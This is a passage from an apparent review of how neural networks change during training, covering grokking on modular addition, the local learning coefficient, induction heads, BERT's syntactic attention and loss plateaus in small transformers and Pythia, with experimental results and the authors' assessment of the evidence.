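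In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to modular addition. They treated $P$ as the size of the system and used the same architecture for every $P$, a two-layer transformer of width 128. Their order parameter compares the variance of the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variance along all the others, so it is high when a few patterns dominate. They tested 13 values of $P$ and ten fractions of pairs used for training, with 50 seeds for each combination.

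The change from diffuse to concentrated activity did get sharper as $P$ grew. For each $P$, they also plotted the Binder cumulant, a standard statistic of the spread across seeds, against the training fraction. In a true phase transition, the curves should all cross at about the same point, and they crossed near a fraction of 0.39. In a second experiment with six values of $P$ up to 397, the estimated crossing was 0.418, and the spread of the estimates fell from 0.057 to 0.019.

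The variance across seeds peaks near the transition. If the change were only a smooth crossover, the height of this peak should level off for large $P$, but its growth fit a power law better than the one leveling-off curve that Bi and colleagues tested. The difference in AIC, a score for comparing fitted models, was 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. With one data point per value of $P$, a difference of 11.4 means that the leveling-off curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. This is decent evidence against that curve, but other smooth curves might fit better.

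The results do not establish what kind of transition this is. In a first-order transition, such as freezing, two phases coexist at the transition point, while in a continuous transition they merge. The Binder cumulant became negative at the two largest values of $P$, which suggests a first-order transition. However, runs with different random seeds should then also have split into two groups, and they did not.

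The larger limitation is that Bi and colleagues measured the networks at the end of training, so the transition they found occurs as the training fraction grows, not as training goes on. The networks could have changed suddenly or gradually within each run and still produced a sharp boundary between the fractions at which they end up generalizing and those at which they don't.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, did treat training time as the variable that drives the transition. They trained 30 two-layer networks with $P = 97$ and used the squared size of the weights as the order parameter. Two ways of estimating the exponents that describe behavior near a critical point agreed within 1–10%. The theory requires neurons to have positions, which the researchers had to construct, and this makes the agreement less impressive. They also point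 out that their order parameter, unlike magnetization, doesn't vanish on either side of the transition. The more useful result is that differences between runs in the size of the weights peaked at epoch 118, while test accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145, so the internal change again came first.

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, 2026) reports a related transition in how changes to the gradient spread through a network. Its main experiments use the same four examples for training and testing, so they can't show delayed generalization and are weak evidence about grokking.

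### Holding the weights at a fixed size

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) intervened during training and studied the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. In a small network without attention, with $P = 59$, the norm rose during memorization, then fell under weight decay. The network generalized when the norm reached about 55, and this value changed by only 1–2% when the training fraction went from 0.30 to 0.65.

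This could mean that the network can't generalize until its norm falls to 55. To test this, Truong and colleagues waited until the network had memorized the training pairs, then rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The table gives the median number of steps, over 16 seeds, until test accuracy reached 90%:

| Norm held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
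|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalized at every one of these norms, so there was no critical norm, but higher norms delayed generalization. Over most of the range, a 10% higher norm roughly doubled the delay. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, a norm of 71 at the lower learning rate would have seemed to prevent generalization altogether. Truong and colleagues say they had earlier drawn that conclusion.

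Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path. Holding the norm low sped up generalization about as much as stronger weight decay did, so only the delay at high norms is clearly separate from the effect of weight decay. The result also depends on the architecture. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network, the total norm no longer controlled the delay. Removing the normalization made the delay depend on the total norm again, with a steeper exponential.

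This kind of experiment can establish a cause, and it shows that the norm affects the timing in these networks, but it doesn't show how. The Fourier pattern in the weights grew while the norm fell, and Truong and colleagues did not intervene on the circuit itself. A high norm might slow the formation of the circuit, the removal of the memorizing components, or both.

### Escape over a barrier or slow relaxation

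If memorization and generalization are separate minima of the loss, a barrier between them could explain the delay. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed an example in a three-layer linear network with two patterns to learn. Without weight decay, the state in which the network has not learned a pattern is only a saddle point. With weight decay and at least three layers, it becomes a local minimum, because very small weights add more to the decay penalty than they subtract from the error. The network then needs random noise to escape.

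From random starting weights, the network learned both patterns in about 10 epochs. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it in the state with one pattern missing, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then escaped abruptly. Noise from small batches acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If noise drives the escape, the logarithm of the waiting time should be linear in the inverse of that temperature. They varied the learning rate tenfold, and a straight line fit well ($R^2 = 0.991$). But the slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times as high as the lowest barrier they calculated from the loss. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

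The experiment shows that noise-driven escape can produce a long wait and a sudden drop, but it doesn't explain the standard case of grokking. A linear network can't memorize arbitrary training examples, and the experimenters had to place this one in the trap by hand. More importantly, Nanda et al. and Truong et al. used the whole training set at every step, so their networks grokked without batch noise to carry them over a barrier.

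Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, argue that grokking lacks the barrier that a first-order transition requires. They trained one-layer transformers with $P = 67$ and estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space, for each combination of training loss and test accuracy. Entropy didn't dip between the memorizing and generalizing states, and the generalizing states took up far more volume. In their view, training resembles cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass. The network fits the training data quickly, gets stuck in an unusual state, and then drifts slowly toward a more typical one. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) interprets grokking the same way.

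To show that the delay comes from the optimizer, they designed another one that pushes the weights toward regions of weight space they haven't visited. It almost eliminated the delay and often found generalizing solutions with a high weight norm, so a high norm doesn't have to mean a long delay. This is consistent with the measurements of Truong and colleagues, who used the standard optimizer AdamW, but it suggests that their delay law describes how AdamW moves through weight space rather than a property of the solutions.

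The missing entropy barrier is good evidence against the simplest first-order explanation, but it can't exclude every barrier. Two groups of weights can have the same training loss and similar test accuracy and still be far apart, so a map with only these two coordinates could miss a barrier between them. The finite-size study also leaves the question open, since its two tests for a first-order transition gave conflicting results. For now, slow relaxation better describes the standard experiments, mostly because delayed generalization occurs in them without batch noise.

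### Which solution is preferred, and when training reaches it

SLT offers an explanation for why the drift goes toward generalization. Both solutions have almost zero training loss, so free energy favors the one with the lower LLC. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, calculated the coefficient for two-layer networks whose hidden units square their input. For a typical solution in which all $K$ units are active,

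$$\lambda = \frac{K(3P-1)}{2}$$

as long as $K$ isn't extremely large. Each unit has $3P$ weights, $2P$ incoming and $P$ outgoing, but one direction doesn't matter, because larger incoming weights can offset smaller outgoing ones. With $P = 59$ and 100 units, $\lambda$ is 8,800, barely below the 8,850 of a regular model with as many weights. If a special solution needs only 20 distinct units, the same reasoning gives 1,760. The formula has conditions, including that the solution is otherwise typical, and a highly structured solution may violate them.

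Cullen and colleagues conclude that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. In their experiments, the estimated LLC followed the onset of generalization. Larsson also derived a drift toward a lower LLC, for noisy training at zero loss.

They distinguish this preference from the timing of generalization. With a fixed data set and equal training losses, the generalizing solution is favored throughout the plateau, so the delay has to come from the optimizer. This is compatible with both slow relaxation and the effect of the weight norm. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that the LLC falls just as generalization begins, but for transformers trained by SGD it uses "phase transition" only to describe an abrupt change in the metrics.

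Vaintrob raises a more basic objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The free energy formula is exact for a fixed network in the limit of unlimited data, but real networks have so many weights that they may never approach that limit. Mean-field theory, a different approximation, predicts the results of Bayesian sampling well for modular addition with squared error. It treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a common distribution, so the free energy depends mainly on that distribution rather than on the neighborhood of a single best solution. Vaintrob accepts that LLC estimates distinguish memorizing from generalizing networks. The estimates can therefore be useful even if the theory doesn't explain their values, and the closed-form coefficients need testing against networks of realistic size.

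### The Clock and the Pizza

None of these theories predicts which algorithm a network will learn. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on modular addition with $P = 59$ and found at least two algorithms that reach 100% accuracy. One is the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which they call the Clock because it adds angles. The other also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to identify that line. They call this algorithm the Pizza because the lines divide the disk into slices.

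The Pizza algorithm has a weakness. If the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is near the center, where all the lines meet. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. In the scores, this appears as an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so a pair opposite on one circle isn't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a Clock network with three circles.

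Accuracy in the intact networks doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, so Zhong and colleagues compared how a score responds to small changes in each input. The midpoint depends equally on both inputs, so the two responses should match in a Pizza network. Their similarity was 99.37% in the example Pizza network and 33.36% in the example Clock network. The researchers then varied how much the attention heads could adapt to the input. Networks with little adaptation learned the Pizza and those with more learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more adaptive attention to learn the Clock. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only about a third of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles.

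The experiment shows that a network's accuracy could stay at exactly 100% if it changed from one algorithm to the other during training. The experiment compared separate networks, so it didn't observe such a change. A continuous metric might reveal one, because the Pizza is less confident about nearly opposite inputs, but only if someone looked at those pairs instead of the average over all pairs.

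### When the mechanism changed

The first network that Nanda and colleagues studied changed its mechanism during a single training run without affecting its training accuracy. At the end of memorization, removing the five key frequencies did little harm to performance on the training pairs. By epoch 9,400, removing them did a lot of harm, although the intact network answered those pairs as well as before. The change took about 8,000 epochs. Test accuracy jumped when the older mechanism stopped interfering, so the jump is a poor guide to when the new mechanism formed.

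A more direct test would be to suppress the five frequencies during the plateau, continue training, and measure how much later the jump comes. The experiments with the weight norm show that intervening can change the delay, but they change every component at once. Until someone separates the growth of the circuit from the removal of memorization, the order of events is better established than the cause of the delay.

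At epoch 5,000, the network behaves like a pure memorizer, answering every training pair correctly and failing on the others. Anyone who examined that checkpoint and explained the network from its behavior alone would miss a trigonometric circuit that had been growing for more than 3,000 epochs.

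## Induction heads and grammar heads in small language models

The experiments on modular addition changed when the jump happened but did not interfere with the new circuit as it formed. Researchers have come closer to doing that in small language models, for two kinds of attention heads. Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, and grammar heads connect grammatically related words.

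### Two heads that continue a repeated sequence

If a text so far consists of the tokens A B C A B, an induction head predicts that C comes next, because C followed B earlier in the text. A model that predicts only from which tokens usually follow B in its training data would ignore that earlier occurrence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied such heads in 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion weights.

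An attention head works by comparison. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position in the text so far, and takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match the query best. At the second B, the model has to find C, but the only thing that makes C the right token is that B came before it. The search therefore takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of C then also contains information about B.
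2. The induction head in a later layer uses the current token, B, as its query. It finds the position that contains information about a preceding B, and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

The induction rule works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more probable as the next one. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form an induction circuit, because a head can't use the output of another head in the same layer.

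### A bump in the loss

Olsson and colleagues measured how much models gain from a longer context, an ability they call in-context learning, by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Before the rise, the ratio was less than 1.2.

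Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss fell faster than just before or after. Nothing similar happened at any other point in training. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

The measure is a difference between two average losses, so a scoring threshold can't have produced the rise. The changes on individual tokens also fit the proposed mechanism. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys", which had appeared before. But they got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should cause this error, and it is hard to see why a general improvement would.

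The change is less abrupt than often described. It takes up only 1–2% of a large model's training, but it lasts about as long as all the training before it. In the small models, it ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens, longer than the training that preceded it. The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, but the large ones had only about 15, with the step number doubling from one to the next. For most of the large models, only one checkpoint, at around 4.3 billion tokens, falls within the change, so we can't tell how quickly their heads formed.

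### Moving the transition

Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from their small models and measured the loss again. In models without MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately), almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. They call these ablations their strongest evidence, which seems right as evidence of which heads produce in-context learning in a given checkpoint.

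But ablation doesn't show that the formation of these heads caused the jump. The models might have learned something more general in this window, such as how to pass information from one layer to the next. Induction heads would then be one of several results, and the others might also have contributed to the jump.

To test the cause, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction head could form more easily. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

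$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The mixing share $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1, and the model learns it along with its other weights. The key at C can now contain information about B without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for the whole circuit.

If induction heads cause the rise, the modification should let one-layer models acquire in-context learning and make two-layer models acquire it earlier, and both happened. The ordinary and modified models followed the same training schedule, so a change in the learning rate can't explain the difference in timing. The one-layer result also counts against the more general explanation, because one-layer models can't pass information from one layer to another.

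The smeared key changes how easily one component forms, and the ability then appears at a different point in training. This is stronger evidence about the transition than removing a head from the finished model, because the finished model may also need components that formed long before the jump or took over long after it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of induction heads, because smearing makes information about the previous token available to the whole model, and other mechanisms that need it may also have formed sooner. Olsson and colleagues also tried smearing only in models with one or two layers. They had no ablations for their largest models either, so the evidence there is mostly a match in timing.

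### More than one head, and more than one circuit

Later work has complicated the explanation that a single circuit switches on. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments from 2024 in which many heads developed induction behavior gradually. The heads' contributions mostly added together, and their combined effect produced the sharp rise.

Induction heads can also later change their role. In 2025 work that Barez and colleagues cite, some became function vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. These heads come to account for most of the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. The in-context learning score may not show this change. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so maintaining a constant gain of 0.4 nats probably gets harder and may require new mechanisms.

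Different circuits can produce the same behavior. Olsson and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 uses another circuit to complete repeated sequences. In this circuit, an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after that one. This requires the model to store positions along with its other information, which Olsson's own models don't do.

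### Why the plateau ends in a cliff

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give a theory of how a smooth change in two parts of the circuit can produce a sharp drop in the loss. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with ten possible states. In each sequence, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. The training data uses $K$ different tables.

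When $K$ is large, the network first predicts each state according to how often it has occurred in the sequence so far. Much later, it abruptly begins to predict from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction head.

Gibson and colleagues simplified the transformer until only eight parameters controlled its output and the content-based part of its attention, with separate weights for relative position. The simplified model had the same plateau and drop, and two parameters accounted for most of the change. The first, $\delta$, sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state. The second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions where the stored previous state matches the current one. Neither parameter helps much without the other. In a rough calculation, the leading term in their effect on the loss is proportional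 to the product $\beta\delta$, as it is for the two weights of a deep linear network, and the starting point is a saddle.

A more careful calculation shows that the starting point is not quite a saddle, because two weak biases in the data push both parameters in the right direction. On the plateau, they grow at nearly constant rates:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

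Here $N$ is the length of the sequences and $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$. The constants $I$ and $F_1$ depend on the tables. In these experiments $F_1$ is about 0.08. It is positive because a sequence returns to the state it was in two steps earlier slightly more often than it would by chance.

The loss hardly changes while $\beta$ and $\delta$ are small, then drops steeply once they reach around 1, because attention depends on them exponentially. With 256 positions, the first layer gives the previous state a share of $e^{\delta}/(e^{\delta} + 255)$ of its attention. This share is 0.4% at $\delta = 0$, 7% at $\delta = 3$, 37% at $\delta = 5$ and 81% at $\delta = 7$.

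Gibson and colleagues confirmed two predictions of the theory. First, when the network predicts only the last state of each sequence, the wait should grow roughly as $N/\log N$, so sequences four times as long should make it about three times as long. Second, removing the correlation behind $F_1$ from the data should make $\delta$ grow as $t^2$ instead of $t$. The theory doesn't cover more sophisticated optimizers or ways of encoding position, and it is far from a theory of large language models. But it gives a clear case in which a jump marks a new mechanism whose parts grew steadily throughout the plateau.

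### Grammar in BERT

BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns by filling in hidden words in a text. Some of its attention heads specialize in grammatical relations. In "The old dog chased a cat", one head may connect "old" to "dog" and another "chased" to "cat". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this syntactic attention structure and investigates when it forms and whether the model needs it.

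They trained BERT from scratch with three seeds and followed it for 300,000 steps. To measure the structure, they used the attention weights to guess which words belong together and compared the guesses with annotated sentences. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, and the model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

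In every run, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. The attention structure appeared suddenly at the start of this drop and then leveled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply later in the drop. Both transitions remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous metrics, so the choice of metric can't explain them either.

The order of events suggests that the structure makes the ability possible. But across seeds, models with more of the structure did not do better on grammar, so someone who looked only at finished models might conclude that the structure is a side effect.

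Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the loss that depends on how much attention the model pays between grammatically related words:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \times (\text{attention between related words})$$

A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sharp rise in grammatical ability and kept the loss higher. Promoting it made the structure form sooner and lowered the loss at first, but the model ended up worse than an ordinary BERT.

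Suppression shows that the model needs this attention while it learns. Chen and colleagues add that ablation can mislead, since removing a component can do damage merely because other components have become entangled with it. But their own intervention is also broad. The penalty discourages attention between grammatically related words for any purpose, and these words are often useful clues to each other's meaning, so some of the harm to grammar may come from blocking this information in general.

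With the structure suppressed, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop, so the model had found a competing strategy. Chen and colleagues also trained a model with the structure suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps. It did better than the ordinary model, even after both had acquired the structure and the grammatical ability, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst when suppression ended in the middle of the early transition. When suppression lasted longer, the structure had trouble forming at all.

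The mechanism the model later uses therefore depends on when the alternatives could develop, as well as on which mechanisms help it predict the training data. Chen and colleagues don't know what the competing strategy computes.

### Ten stages in two transformers

Both studies started from a structure researchers already knew how to measure. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead divided training into stages without first specifying a mechanism. They identified the stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower when more of the nearby weights do almost as well, and then examined the model for changes in each stage.

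One of their models is a two-layer transformer with about 3 million weights and no MLP layers, trained on ordinary text. The other has about 50,000 weights and learns linear regression in context. Each prompt contains input-output pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The rule is different in each prompt. In the table, LM marks the language model's stages and LR marks the regression model's.

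| Stage | Steps | What forms or changes | Change in loss | Change in LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions from the current token alone | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | common short sequences, use of position | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | nothing significant found | −0.34 | +1.8 |
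| LR1 | 0–1,000 | best prediction without using the examples | −0.32 | +21.4 |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | learning from the examples | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | specialization to typical inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | further specialization | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | nothing significant found | −0.03 | +3.6 |

A stage begins and ends where the smoothed LLC curve is briefly flat when plotted against the logarithm of the training step. The boundaries depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the cutoff for what counts as flat, but training each model with four more seeds gave similar stages, with some variation late in the language model's training.

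The loss alone would not reveal most of these stages. In the regression model, the loss clearly shows the ends of LR1 and LR2 but not the later boundaries. In the language model, it shows none of the boundaries clearly. The loss fell by an average of 2.6 per thousand steps in LM1, then by 0.22, 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 in the following stages. Even the stage in which induction heads formed looks, on average, like part of a steady slowdown. The curvature of the loss surface could not replace the LLC either, because it missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model.

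Hoogland and colleagues found signs of the induction circuit during LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had measurably changed. The heads that would later form the circuit had begun to write to and read from the same directions in the model's internal activity. This overlap is a progress measure and, as usual, a retrospective one, because they used the finished circuit to choose which pairs of heads to examine.

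The early stages seem to be common in larger models too. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Simple heuristics, including word frequency, explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word predictions, and the pattern of change during training was very similar across models. Some of these models were Mamba and RWKV networks, which have no standard attention heads, so the same sequence of behavioral phases can occur in networks with different internal mechanisms.

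### Stages with a falling LLC

The three stages in which the LLC fell are the hardest to explain. In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, a network moves to more complex solutions, and in the toy model of superposition, the LLC usually rose when the loss dropped. In LM3, LR3 and LR4, the LLC and the loss both fell, so the trade-off in the free energy formula can't easily explain why the model didn't reach the later solution sooner. The delay probably comes from the way training moves through weight space.

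For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues have a partial explanation. In LR3 and LR4, many weights in the last normalization layer shrank to zero, and the model's output came to depend on only a few internal dimensions. Changes to many other weights then had no effect on the output, which would lower the LLC. During the same stages, the model got worse at learning from prompts with unusually large inputs, although it kept improving on typical ones.

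The fall in LM3 is small, and they suggest only that it may come from interactions between heads. The theory requires checkpoints to be at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints during training are not. The estimates were still stable in practice, and no one has fully explained why.

A larger limitation is that the researchers identified the stages from the LLC and then looked for structures to match them, mostly ones that Olsson and colleagues had already described. Researchers who measure enough things will probably find some change in any long stretch of training. The matches are more convincing for LM4, where induction heads and in-context learning both develop clearly, than for the later regression stages, where the structural change is less specific. Barez and colleagues note that no one has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened. Hoogland and colleagues call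 their evidence suggestive and leave it to future work to show that changes in the LLC and in structure are causally connected.

### The LLC of a single head

A whole-model LLC can't show which component changed. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) adapted the measure to parts of the same language model. They let one head's weights vary and kept all the model's other weights fixed. They could also estimate the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to see how much the head's exact weights matter for that text.

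The curves for different heads were similar at first, but later separated into groups that matched the heads' functions at the end of training, with previous-token heads in one group and induction heads in another. In the second layer, the heads with the highest LLC had memorized the most multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that may have other tokens between them. Heads with a low LLC followed simple rules, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify what a head does.

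Wang and colleagues then used the measure to predict how one of the model's two induction heads had specialized. At the end of training, the two heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. To check, they removed each head in turn and looked for the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher LLC on code, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters. This test could have contradicted the prediction, so it is better evidence than identifying a stage first and then finding a change in behavior that matches it.

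They also found a possible reason for the odd behavior of the LLC in LM3. From around this stage, the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model fell relative to their LLCs on ordinary text. A one-layer model can predict only simple multigrams, so the fall suggests that the heads were losing some of what they had learned about these patterns. This makes sense for heads that later became previous-token or induction heads, because their function changed. But first-layer heads that continued to process multigrams showed the same change. Wang and colleagues concluded that heads in the two layers had begun to form a circuit for predicting more complex multigrams, and found support for this circuit with other methods.

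If so, the model reorganized an existing mechanism and built a new one in the same stage, while the overall loss fell by only 0.18. The method requires a lot of computation, however, and Wang and colleagues demonstrated it only in this small model, where they could compare the results with what the heads do.

### A general solution that doesn't last

A model can also lose a general solution after learning it. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers on regression problems like those above, but drew the hidden rules from a fixed set. When the set was of intermediate size, the models at first behaved like ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a linear rule from the examples while favoring small coefficients. This method works for rules the model has never seen. Later, the models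 specialized in the rules from their training data.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by the trade-off in the free energy formula. The general solution is simpler than the specialized one but has a higher loss on the training distribution, so the specialized solution should replace it once accuracy matters enough. Their LLC measurements support this explanation. The explanation fits a rising LLC better than it fits the falls in LR3 and LR4, where the model had an unlimited supply of new rules and could not memorize a fixed set. As in the toy model of superposition, it relies on an analogy between training and Bayesian inference.

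Gibson and colleagues found a similar replacement at the level of circuits. With fewer than about 94 probability tables, their network memorized the tables and never formed an induction head, but with more tables it formed one. At 94 tables, some of the 64 runs on the same set of tables formed the head early, and the rest had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

This threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. The number of tables needed for an induction head to form roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of previous-state attention, and rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the network which table each sequence came from. Slowing the learning of previous-state attention is a more precise intervention than the smeared key because it changes neither the architecture nor the possible solutions.

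With between 94 and an estimated 7,000 tables, the induction head formed and later gave way to a memorizing circuit. In this circuit, the second attention layer averaged information about pairs of neighboring states over the whole sequence instead of searching for matches to the current state. Later layers used this average to recognize the table. Gibson and colleagues confirmed this by patching. When they replaced one sequence's average with the average from a sequence that followed another table, the network predicted according to that table.

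The induction head appeared with a steep drop in the training loss. A memorizing circuit then gradually replaced it while the training loss continued to fall. This circuit failed on sequences from new tables, which the induction head had handled well. Someone who watched only the training loss would not notice that the model had lost this more general ability.

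## Copying and pattern completion in Pythia

In the two-layer model of Gibson and colleagues, two attention parameters grew throughout a plateau, and the loss dropped only once both were large. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found similar hidden progress in small transformers on several other tasks, and could lengthen or shorten the plateau by changing the attention. Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues then tested this idea in the Pythia language models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They gave an earlier checkpoint the attention patterns of a later one to see whether the earlier one would gain the ability it lacked.

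### A right answer followed by repetition

Gopalani and Hu's main task is a moving sum. The model reads 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, repeats the first, and then gives the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. If the input starts 5, 9, 14, the output should start 5, 14, 6. One attention head is enough if, at each output, it attends to the numbers it has to add. Every training step used new random sequences, so memorization can't explain the delay the way it does in grokking.

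Within about 50 steps, the model had learned to copy the first number, but it filled most of the remaining places with repetitions. About 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. The hidden states (the vectors from which the model computes its outputs) also became nearly parallel across positions. Excluding the first position, their average cosine similarity was about 0.95, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The last layer therefore received almost the same input at each of these positions and could hardly give different answers. This similarity was absent at the start of training and arose in the attention layer.

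Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the positions needed for each sum. It rose from near zero to about 0.8, and much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling. This measure of progress doesn't require a finished network, because the task determines the right attention pattern.

To test whether attention was slowing learning, the researchers multiplied the attention at the right positions by a constant during training. With a factor of 10 from the start, the model learned faster and the similarity peaked at about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 made the plateau much longer. They also froze the attention weights and embeddings at their values from a finished run and trained the other layers from scratch. This removed the plateau, but freezing the finished MLP instead did not. It seems fairly clear that, at least for this task, the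 model spends the plateau learning where to attend.

The model learned different partial solutions in other tasks. In multi-digit addition, it first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When it had to rearrange a sequence, it first produced the right numbers in the wrong order. Repetition may be the easiest thing for a transformer to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the task was to output the first number 16 times.

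Large language models go through a similar phase. Gopalani and Hu had early Pythia checkpoints with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 science questions. The average similarity of the hidden states was 0.4–0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were just one repeated token, such as a line break. In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

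Nearly parallel hidden states may help explain the first plateau in a language model's training, but this phase ends too early to explain most later jumps in particular abilities. When Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights on the Pythia recipe, but with different text, none could complete a repeated number string even after 5,000 steps.

### Why attention learns late

Gopalani and Hu leave open why the right attention pattern takes so long to learn. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, give an explanation using a model simple enough to analyze. It receives $T$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates each, and the target is a fixed linear function of the last one. Attention starts out equal for all $T$ vectors. Let $w$ be the progress of the output weights toward the right function, and $a$ the lead of the last vector's attention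 score over the others. Both start at zero, and near the start of training they obey

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1 + a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

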